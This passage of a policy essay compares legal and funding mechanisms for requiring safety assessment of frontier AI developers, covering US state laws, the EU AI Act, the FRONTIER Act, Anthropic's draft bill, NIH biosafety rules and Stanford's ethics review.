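The main objection to voluntary certification is that the least careful developer can stay out. For example, if four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident each year and a fifth has a 10% chance, the expected total is 0.14 incidents a year. If the four careful developers join a scheme that halves their risk, the total falls to 0.12, a reduction of 14%. Lowering only the fifth developer's risk to 1% would instead cut the total to 0.05, a reduction of 64%.

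Customers and insurers can get a reluctant developer to seek certification only if the developer needs them. A company that trains models for its own research with its owners' money may gain nothing from a certificate, and would then have no reason to apply, however accurate the assessment is.

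## Mandatory assessment: what the law can require and enforce

A law can bind a developer that has nothing to gain from a certificate, but only if that developer falls within its scope. The three American states with frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so those duties would not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing.

### Four duties

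A legislature can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to undergo an audit, to pass an audit, or to obtain approval before it trains or uses a model. If Pellworth only had to publish, it would describe how it tests its research model, and nobody would check the description. If it also had to undergo an audit, the assessor would report the unanswered alerts, but Pellworth could carry on as before. If it had to pass the audit, it would need to deal with the alerts or face a penalty. If it needed prior approval, it could not begin its next training run until somebody with authority agreed.

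A duty to undergo an audit can become a duty to pass it. This happens if the law also requires Pellworth to follow its own framework, because any departure the auditor finds is then evidence of an offence. However, Pellworth wrote the standard it has to meet and can change it.

### What the enacted laws require

California's SB 53 mainly requires publication. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own promises, but the law does not require anyone outside the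 company to check whether it kept them. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. A loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, which helps explain the doubt over whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to the California law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared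 with 15 days under California's law.

Illinois became the first state to require an outside audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the extra year gives developers time to prepare. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers' frameworks must cover risks from the internal use of models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the audit should reach well into the development programme.

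The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines but covers less of the programme. Since August 2025, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model.

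However, the Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. According to the Act's recitals, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach could well have been exempt. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

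China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Its trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, apply to companies as well as universities and research institutes. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee, and it can't begin a project covered by the measures until the committee approves it. Outside experts must then review the committee's decision if the project is on a list of higher-risk work, which includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where health or safety is at risk. In August 2025, the industry ministry published more specific draft rules for AI.

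The committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research, so in most cases the developer is approving its own work. The list also reflects the Chinese government's priorities. It has no specific entry for training very capable general-purpose models, although particular models may fall under one of the existing entries.

| Law | In effect | Strongest duty on the development programme | Maximum fine |
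|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Undergo a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks, with exemptions for research and pre-market work | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
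| China, ethics review measures | December 2023 | Obtain approval before sensitive research begins | Depends on other laws |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have checked whether large developers followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would have taken place twice a year.

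The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

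Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer must publish a framework, follow it, and have a third party audit its compliance every year.

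A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for internal use. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.

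The bill defines "safe enough", which most standards do not. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. But this sets no upper limit on risk. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1-in-100 chance of causing $500 billion of damage would meet the definition, because the expected damage is $5 billion. The rule allows more risk as models become more valuable, even if the people harmed are not the people who benefit.

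Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that gets a bad adequacy assessment has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is enough. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses an assessment, withholds access or misreports its response. The bill does not currently require the developer to pass the assessment. It also does not directly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, though the department could write rules that do.

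Another provision bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but nobody has to judge whether the company is safe.

The future of H.R. 9925 is uncertain. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate were also running into disagreements that month (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

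Assessments would be slow to start even if the bill passed quickly. If a new Congress enacted the same text in March 2027 and the department licensed the first IVO at the end of that year, the very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. The first adequacy report could arrive as late as mid-2029. The yearly compliance audits would begin sooner, by March 2028.

### Anthropic's draft

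On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluation but is weaker in several respects.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | For adequacy, IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with the department and certify their own competence |
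| Who sets the rules for assessment | The department, which can update them | Congress only |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, after the department petitions it |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides at least new ones | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer pay its assessor as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluator to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline for IVOs.

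Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects most to the lack of licensing and to the court procedure. Under the draft bill, the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

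A court hearing protects a developer from a government that might use safety as a pretext, which is a real concern. But the FRONTIER Act also lets a developer challenge an order, while allowing the government to stop the danger first. Anthropic has said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise the wording. On 7 December, Dario Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

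Commentators disagree about how much state law the FRONTIER Act would override, and the bill's wording does not settle the question. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes it as taking precedence over new state laws, while Hashim thinks it would also displace the existing ones in California, New York and Illinois. The bill says that states may not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The word "enforce" suggests that this covers existing laws, but "new" suggests that it does not. The provision has no end date, unlike the three-year freeze in the earlier draft. Under either reading, the Act would probably block AB 1, which would place embedded evaluators in California's largest developers.

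### Stopping work, and approving it beforehand

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

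This power is useful only if the government finds out in time. OpenAI's staff had warning signs about two months before the company linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. Unlike SB 53, it would count a loss of control as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. This should lead to earlier reports, but a developer that doesn't understand what it has seen still won't report it.

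Prior approval avoids this dependence because work can't start until somebody has looked at it. It also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a model is safe enough, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Under an emergency order, the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

Mandatory review delays safe work as well as dangerous work. Suppose a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a review would prevent 60% of such disasters. The expected damage is $5 million, so the review is worth 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million. If each week of delay costs $1 million, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than three weeks. The limit is about two days for a run with a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same damage, and 30 weeks for one with a 1-in-100 chance.

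These figures are invented, but they suggest reserving prior approval for the few activities with the greatest potential for harm, such as the largest training runs or giving a new model access to the internet. The reviewer also needs a deadline and enough staff to meet it. A shortage of assessors would reduce the rule to a filing requirement if missing the deadline meant automatic approval, and could halt the industry if it meant automatic refusal.

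### When a penalty changes behaviour

Suppose a law covered Pellworth and required the $4 million of safety improvements from the earlier example. If Pellworth cares only about money, it complies when

cost of compliance < chance of detection × penalty.

The table assumes a 50% chance of detection. All the figures are illustrative.

| Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice for Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
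| A fine of $1 million | $0.5 million | Break the rule |
| A fine of $3 million | $1.5 million | Break the rule |
| A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days | $15 million | Comply |
| A suspension that costs $50 million | $25 million | Comply |

A single $1 million fine would be too small to make compliance worthwhile, even if detection were certain. All three state laws have this weakness, although a court might count several violations in one case. In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million, which would make compliance worthwhile if the chance of detection were above 1.3%.

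Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. If an annual audit raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine rises by only $400,000, which is too little to change what Pellworth does. If the penalty is a suspension that would cost the company $50 million, the same audit raises the expected cost from $5 million to $25 million.

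A severe penalty deters little if nobody expects the regulator to use it. If there is a 50% chance of detection but only a 10% chance that the regulator will then suspend the model, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and Pellworth breaks the rule. A regulator may well hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or government departments rely on. Smaller penalties that it would use, such as daily fines, can therefore deter more than a suspension it is unlikely to impose.

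False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply. If the assessor finds fault with 45% of developers that comply and 50% of those that don't, complying lowers Pellworth's chance of a suspension by only five percentage points. That saves it $2.5 million on average, less than the $4 million cost of complying. A mandatory scheme therefore needs an accurate assessment as much as a voluntary one does.

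A fine imposed after a disaster cannot deter a company from risking more than it owns. If a company is worth $100 million, its owners lose the same amount in a $5 billion disaster as in a $100 million one. For rare catastrophes, the law has to penalise companies for missing safeguards, because after a disaster there may be no company left to punish.

### Random inspections in California workplaces

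The best evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen some establishments in dangerous industries for inspection. The study compared 409 of these with 409 similar establishments that had been eligible but not chosen.

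Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or the companies' chances of survival. They could have missed a small loss, but the result makes it unlikely that inspections routinely ruin businesses.

Both groups were subject to the same safety laws, so the experiment measured the added effect of enforcing them. Developers under SB 53 are like the uninspected group, because they must follow their frameworks but nobody inspects them.

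The comparison has limits. Factory and building-site inspectors look for familiar hazards, such as an unguarded saw, and can order a known remedy, but an AI assessor often has neither a settled list of hazards nor a proven fix. Workplace injuries are also frequent enough to count, whereas the disasters that a frontier AI law is mainly meant to prevent have not happened. The study best supports unannounced checks of basic safeguards, such as isolation and responses to alerts, where an inspector can recognise a fault on sight.

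### When the law accepts a private certificate

A government can require assessment without carrying it out itself. To receive payments from Medicare, an American hospital must meet federal safety conditions. It can show that it meets them through inspection by a state agency or accreditation by a private body that the federal government has approved. The law treats an accredited hospital as meeting most of the conditions. The government still sends its own inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals and to those with serious complaints against them, and it can withdraw its approval of the private body.

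*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compares private accreditation with state inspection. It covers about 4.2 million older patients at 3,337 privately accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected ones.

| Outcome | Private accreditation | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
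| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths did not meet the study's strict preset threshold for statistical significance. The difference in medical readmissions did, and so did patients' slightly higher ratings of the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals choose their route, and the two groups differ in size and location. Statistical adjustment can't fully account for such differences, so the study can't establish that either route causes better care.

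The study also can't show whether assessment itself helps, since every hospital in it was assessed. It does suggest that accepting private accreditation did not produce obviously worse results than state inspection. That is modestly good news for a government that lacks the staff to inspect AI developers, although public inspectors backed up the private accreditors.

Europe does something similar with standards. The law presumes that a product conforming to an officially recognised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, the AI Act lets their providers use an approved code of practice to show compliance. New York's new AI office will be able to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, according to Davis Polk. California's SB 813, by contrast, creates no presumption of compliance.

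To accept Pellworth's certificate in place of an audit, Illinois would first compare the certifier's standard with the statute and list any gaps. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would probably leave a large gap, because the certification audit need not check every promise in Pellworth's framework. The certificate would also have to cover the whole programme, and the certifier would have to tell the state immediately of any suspension. The state would repeat some assessments itself and keep its power to investigate.

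Accepting certificates in this way would give developers a reason to seek certification early and spare them a second audit of the same controls. It would also make the certifier's errors more serious, because a mistaken certificate would mislead the regulator as well as customers. The presumption of compliance should therefore end as soon as the state has good evidence against it.

### Objections

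Many critics think assessment methods are too immature for the law to require assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint from OpenAI for relying on audits and evaluations whose methods don't yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

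This objection is strong against a law that requires a model to pass particular tests, but much weaker against a duty to undergo an audit. An assessor doesn't need a mature science of AI to find that nobody answered an alert. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate the evidence needed for better rules. Audits would generate more of it. A sensible sequence would be to require audits now, penalise failures of basic safeguards, and add a duty to pass harder criteria as assessors learn to measure them.

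Compulsory audits could also favour large companies. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 5% for one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers have mostly responded with thresholds that limit which companies are covered. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

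The thresholds solve the cost problem but leave gaps. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to raise its thresholds but not to lower them, even though better algorithms tend to reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. A laboratory with $5 billion in spending and no revenue would be exempt from the Act's audits, though not from its emergency orders. It would be better to base coverage on what a model can do and how much the developer spends, and to subsidise audits for the few small companies that qualify.

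Developers would gain little by leaving a state to avoid its law. RAISE covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains, and SB 315 does the same for Illinois, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A developer that wants customers in those states has to comply wherever its offices are. The EU likewise applies its rules to foreign companies that sell there. Moving a company abroad would also usually cost far more than the few million dollars needed to comply.

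The reply fails for a developer that has no customers and is willing to leave the country. Neither state nor federal law can do much about such a developer without help from other governments.

Opposing sides both allege regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A draft order from President Trump blamed "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as SB 53, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Critics suspect that leading companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. SB 53 is an odd example, because its thresholds put the main burden on the leading companies.

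Anthropic's draft points to a more plausible danger, in which the industry accepts a duty and then weakens it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warns that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim). The best protection is to give several bodies access to the assessment and the power to act on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive the reports and sue, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry. But each developer would still choose its own IVO, so the bill leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

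A compulsory audit can also reassure people more than it should. If customers take a clean report as proof of safety and connect a model to three times as many systems, the total risk rises by 50% even if the risk per system halves. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring IVOs to state the limits of their access and to report within seven days when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The department could also order a second assessment to check the first.

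But the bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody can prove wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. An IVO could lose its licence if a developer it had assessed turned out to be unsafe, but for rare disasters that threat comes too late to do much good. Regularly rechecking its findings would give it a more immediate reason to be careful.

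## How research funders already require safety and ethics approval

A funder can require safety approval without new legislation by making it a condition of its grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has done this for genetic engineering since 1976. A Stanford funding programme has held back AI grants until an ethics panel finished its review, and an English health funder relied for years on another body's certificate. What a researcher can lose under such schemes depends largely on where the funder attaches the condition.

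### Where a funder can attach a condition

When a university laboratory applies for a public grant to train and test AI agents, the funder could refuse to consider the application unless the university already holds a certificate. This is easy to check, but if one application in five succeeds, four of every five applicants will have needed a certified university without winning a grant.

The funder could instead choose the winners first and pay each one only after it passes a review. Far fewer applicants then need a review, and the reviewers can examine a definite plan before anyone has hired staff or collected data. Because the reviewers can't foresee how the plan will change, the funder can require a new check before each year's payment, though it may hesitate to stop a project halfway through.

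The most powerful condition puts the whole institution's funding at risk. Suppose a laboratory could save $200,000 by not isolating its test machines properly, and the funder has a 10% chance of finding out. If only the laboratory's $1 million grant is at risk, the expected loss is $100,000, so the laboratory still saves money. If the university could lose $400 million in research funding, the expected loss is $800,000, even if the funder withdraws that money in only one in 50 of the cases it discovers. The university then has a strong reason to supervise the laboratory itself.

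Funders can also ask about risks without requiring approval, but this is a weak tool. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants about the impact of their work in terms that focus on benefits. Applicants have little incentive to mention a danger that a competitor may leave out.

Conferences can set conditions too, but only after researchers have done the work, when it is too late to prevent an accident during the experiment. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

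| Precedent | Where the condition attaches | Who assesses | How often | If the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | The whole institution | The institution's biosafety committee, and NIH for the riskiest work | Before experiments that need approval | NIH can cut related funding across the institution |
| US policy on dangerous biological research | Release, continuation and the whole institution | The researcher and institution, then a federal body for doubtful cases | Before the award, then at least yearly | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility |
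| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Release | A panel of professors | Before the award, with a yearly check planned | The panel can recommend against funding |
| Horizon Europe | Release and continuation | Ethics experts working for the European Commission | Before the grant, and later if needed | Extra conditions, rejection or termination |
| Athena SWAN | Eligibility | A panel of academics and equality specialists | Every few years | The funder does not shortlist the applicant |
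| AAALAC | The whole institution | Visiting specialists in animal research | Every three years | Loss of accreditation, which does not by itself end NIH funding |

### The NIH Guidelines and privately funded work

The NIH Guidelines cover research with DNA and RNA that scientists have joined together or made chemically. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The institution must also register the committee with NIH and send an update every year. China's ethics-review measures require a similar committee by law.

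The researcher first places the organism in one of four risk groups, ranging from organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults (group 1) to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment (group 4). The researcher then considers what the experiment involves. For example, a laboratory may grow dengue virus, a group 2 organism, at the second of four containment levels, but the Guidelines recommend a higher level for infecting animals with it. For most experiments that carry some risk, the committee must approve the assessment and the containment level before work begins. NIH describes risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process", so the outcome depends heavily on the committee's judgement.

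If a university receives any NIH support for this kind of research, all such research there has to comply, whoever funds it. A project funded by a drug company therefore goes to the same committee as one funded by NIH. If the company's project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its own funding for such research across the university, or require the university to get NIH's approval for each project in advance.

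NIH relies heavily on institutions to report their own problems. Institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents and violations, but must report some exposures immediately, including possible exposures in the two highest-containment types of laboratory. Anyone may also report a breach to NIH. Committees must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

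In August 2026, NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines with a broader policy. The policy would extend the rules to laboratory research with any biohazard, including natural pathogens, at any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). It would still cover research funded by others, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance every four years, instead of updating their committee's registration every year, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026). A few committee members could approve some lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee.

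There is no good estimate of how many accidents the Guidelines have prevented. They apply to almost every large biomedical research university in the United States, so researchers lack a comparison group. The number of reported accidents is also an unreliable measure, because a careful institution may report more of its accidents than a careless one. The proposed policy would require institutions to publish all their incident reports, even those too minor to send to NIH. That would give researchers better data, though it might also discourage staff from reporting.

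The Guidelines also do not cover companies that take no NIH money. NIH has asked for ideas on encouraging them to comply voluntarily, which suggests that it sees this as a gap.

### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that may make it more harmful or more transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve or to design vaccines. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for a 2024 oversight policy that was due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office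 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

Meanwhile, NIH had to decide which projects to stop. NIH (2025) told grant holders to finish checking their projects by 30 June and refused to consider exceptions for work that met the order's definition. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. According to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's leadership called this assessment inappropriate and ordered staff to pause every project on the original list.

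Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Twelve were flagged under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment, which scientists often study to find better drugs. A letter from NIH's deputy director listed another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology led a letter objecting that the suspended research was already under close scrutiny.

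The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for projects that might turn out to be dangerous. The lead researcher attests in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the institution certifies the application. A single federal review body then examines the doubtful cases, within 90 days if possible, and advises the funder. If the funder approves a project, a committee at the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the agreed safety plan. A researcher who finds that the work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

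The review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations that report no concern. At that maximum rate, a researcher who files one false attestation a year for four years has about a 68% chance of being audited at least once. As penalties, the government can revoke current funding and bar a researcher or a whole institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that their compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them. This makes it easier to sue over a false attestation under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

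Institutions with federal life-science funding must also report potentially dangerous research that others pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent oversight, but failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop the research everywhere. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is mostly exempt from the ban until someone proposes to make the agent.

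In September 2026, NIH's website still listed all the flagged projects as paused. The suspension continues until funding agencies have issued their guidance to institutions, which was due by 17 November, and the review process is in place. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

The benefit of the order is unknown, because nobody can say whether any of the paused projects would have caused an outbreak. The government could have avoided some of the disruption, since it stopped the research more than a year before it had a way to clear the safe projects. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said he would rather see investment in facilities and training than a ban that might stop useful research.

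Funding conditions also give political leaders a way to influence research for reasons unrelated to safety. In November 2026, AIBS (2026), an organisation of American biologists, joined 70 others in asking Congress to block a separate proposed rule on federal grants, which they feared would expose NIH's decisions to political interference.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards in the United States protect people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, so they do not review most AI research. A large AI funding programme at Stanford filled part of this gap by agreeing not to release grants until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

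Applicants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The funder chooses proposals on merit, and at least two professors from different fields then review each one. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the review panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can approve a project or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes several times. The panel can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

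One team, for example, planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to testing the system with diverse groups and working with experts in educational equity.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a response. It eventually supported all 41, so the first year doesn't show how the funder would treat a recommendation to refuse funding.

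Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of those who replied, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But 37% of the researchers whom the panel had not asked to respond would repeat it only if the funder required it, which suggests that a voluntary review would have missed some projects. If the process influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share influenced falls from 58% to roughly 38%.

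In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and two of those four described significant changes. Six others expected some effect, but it was too early to identify one. Another had already collected the data in question, so it was too late to act on the panel's concerns. Reviewing a project before releasing the money helps prevent this.

The panel raised new issues for 26 of the 35 small projects, so it did notice things that applicants had missed. But all the evidence about design changes comes from the researchers themselves, and nobody tested whether the changes reduced harm. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure how researchers behaved beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review.

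Some commitments were also rather weak. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in its publications, and the panel accepted this. The concerns were mostly about fairness, misuse and who would benefit. Bernstein and colleagues sorted them into 14 categories, none of which dealt with containing an AI system during the research.

The process took applicants little effort. The statement was about a page long, and none of the interviewees wanted it shorter. Interviewees most consistently asked for more guidance on which risks to consider. Many applicants had described dangers to study participants, which ethics boards already cover. In early rounds, others had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a specific plan for reducing the risk.

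### Ethics appraisal in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, applies a similar review on a much larger scale. Applicants complete a checklist of ethical issues, including a section on AI that covers, for instance, whether a system could discriminate against people, influence human decisions or cause social harm. They then explain how they will deal with any issues that apply.

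After the scientific evaluation, ethics experts screen the proposals the European Commission is considering for funding. They can clear a project, clear it on conditions, or send a complicated case for a full assessment. The conditions might require the team to appoint an independent ethics adviser or submit a risk assessment by a certain month. Conditions become part of the grant agreement, so a team that ignores one breaches its contract. The Commission can also check projects under way, and must reject or terminate any project that proves ethically unacceptable.

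These checks cover research that the EU's AI Act exempts, including work on a model that never reaches the market, but they apply only to the funded project. If a university uses the same computing cluster for an EU project and a private one, the ethics experts have no general authority over the private work. An NIH biosafety committee would have that authority over private genetic research.

There seems to be no published comparison showing whether the appraisal makes AI projects safer. The Commission could count the conditions it imposes, but a project can satisfy many of them by delivering a document. Applicants also know that reviewers will look at their ethics section, so they may drop a risky design before they apply, a benefit that would not appear in the Commission's records.

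### Athena SWAN and English health research

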